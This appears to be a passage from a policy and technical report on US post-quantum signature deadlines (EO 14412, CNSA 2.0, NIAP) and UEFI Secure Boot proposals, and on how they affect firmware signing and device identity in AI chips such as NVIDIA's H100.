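
Some federal systems have less time. Executive Order 14412, which President Trump issued in June 2026, requires agencies to use post-quantum signatures in their "high value assets" and "high impact systems" by the end of 2031. The order covers systems already in use, so an agency could not exempt an AI chip just because it bought the chip years earlier. An October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that none of 24 agencies had fully carried out the three preparatory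 steps it reviewed, according to EconoTimes.

From 1 January 2027, all new acquisitions for US national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 "unless otherwise noted". That date still stood when the NSA issued its warning on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026). The rule applies to every product in these systems that uses public-standard algorithms, so it covers firmware signing and, by the same wording, device identity. The NSA sets no separate date for identity or attestation.

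The January date applies to new purchases, but chips already in national security systems have deadlines too. By the end of 2030, their owners must phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0, and the new algorithms become mandatory at the end of 2031. The agency warns that some equipment may need a "hardware refresh", meaning replacement. Owners of an H100 whose ROM accepts only RSA-3072 will probably have to replace it unless they get a waiver. Stern adds that particular product lines may get their own timetables.

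The first date is also less strict in practice. Commercial security products for these systems usually have to pass an evaluation by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government programme. According to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, a testing laboratory's summary of NIAP's new policy, evaluations that start in 2027 need only meet the older CNSA 1.0, and NIAP will not require CNSA 2.0 for new evaluations until 1 January 2028. CNSA 1.0 accepts RSA-3072 and P-384, so the signature algorithms known or inferred for Hopper and Blackwell would meet that part of the 2027 requirement.

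UEFI is the standard for the firmware that starts most PCs and servers, including those that host AI chips. Yao and Brogan (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, set out proposed changes on behalf of the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard. As of April 2026, the Forum had not approved the changes, and it told manufacturers not to ship products based on them. The proposals concern the host's Secure Boot, which checks operating-system loaders, drivers and the start-up code on add-in cards. They don't change how a GPU checks its own FSP or FMC firmware. They also leave measurement to the Trusted Computing Group and don't cover device identity.

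The main proposal would let a start-up program carry several signatures, for instance an RSA one for older machines and a post-quantum one for newer machines. The computer keeps an allow list, called db, and a block list, called dbx. It would check each program in this order:

1. If the program's hash is on the block list, reject it.
2. If its hash is on the allow list, accept it.
3. If any one of its signatures traces to an entry on the allow list and not to one on the block list, accept it.
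4. Otherwise, reject it.

The third step keeps old machines working, but it doesn't protect against a quantum attacker while an RSA certificate remains on the allow list. The attacker can sign a malicious program with the broken RSA key and leave out the post-quantum signature. NIST's draft describes a stricter form, the dual signature, in which every signature must be valid. Yao and Brogan also allow for composite signatures, which combine a post-quantum algorithm and an older one in a single signature. A machine would be fully protected only when someone removes or blocks the old certificates, which on an AI server would be the owner's job.

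Another proposal would let a current Key Exchange Key, which authorises changes to the two lists, approve more keys of its kind. Operating-system suppliers would then not have to wait for each computer maker to sign the change. However, an attacker who had broken an old RSA key could also add their own key, which could remain after the old one was removed.

Machines already sold would need new firmware from their makers to check post-quantum signatures. In their presentation *Post Quantum Computing*, Yao and Brogan (2026) said that Windows would probably require UEFI version 2.12 or later for post-quantum platforms. They listed older machines as a separate case for updates to the block list.

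The table marks device identity "yes" for the US rules because they cover digital signatures in general, although none of them names chip identity keys.

| Rule or plan | Date | Firmware signing? | Device identity? | Chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's transition report | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in federal systems |
| Executive Order 14412 | End of 2031 for signatures | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the most sensitive federal systems |
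| CNSA 2.0, new acquisitions | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No |
| CNSA 2.0, equipment in use | Phase-out by the end of 2030, mandatory use by the end of 2031 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in national security systems |
| UEFI proposals | None set | The host's start-up software only | No | Only with new host firmware |

Most AI chips belong to private companies, and none of these rules requires a private owner to replace an H100 or a foreign owner to stop using one. The rules will affect the wider market mainly through federal purchasing. If NVIDIA wants to keep selling to federal agencies, it will need post-quantum signatures in its new chips, and it would have little reason to make a weaker version for everyone else.
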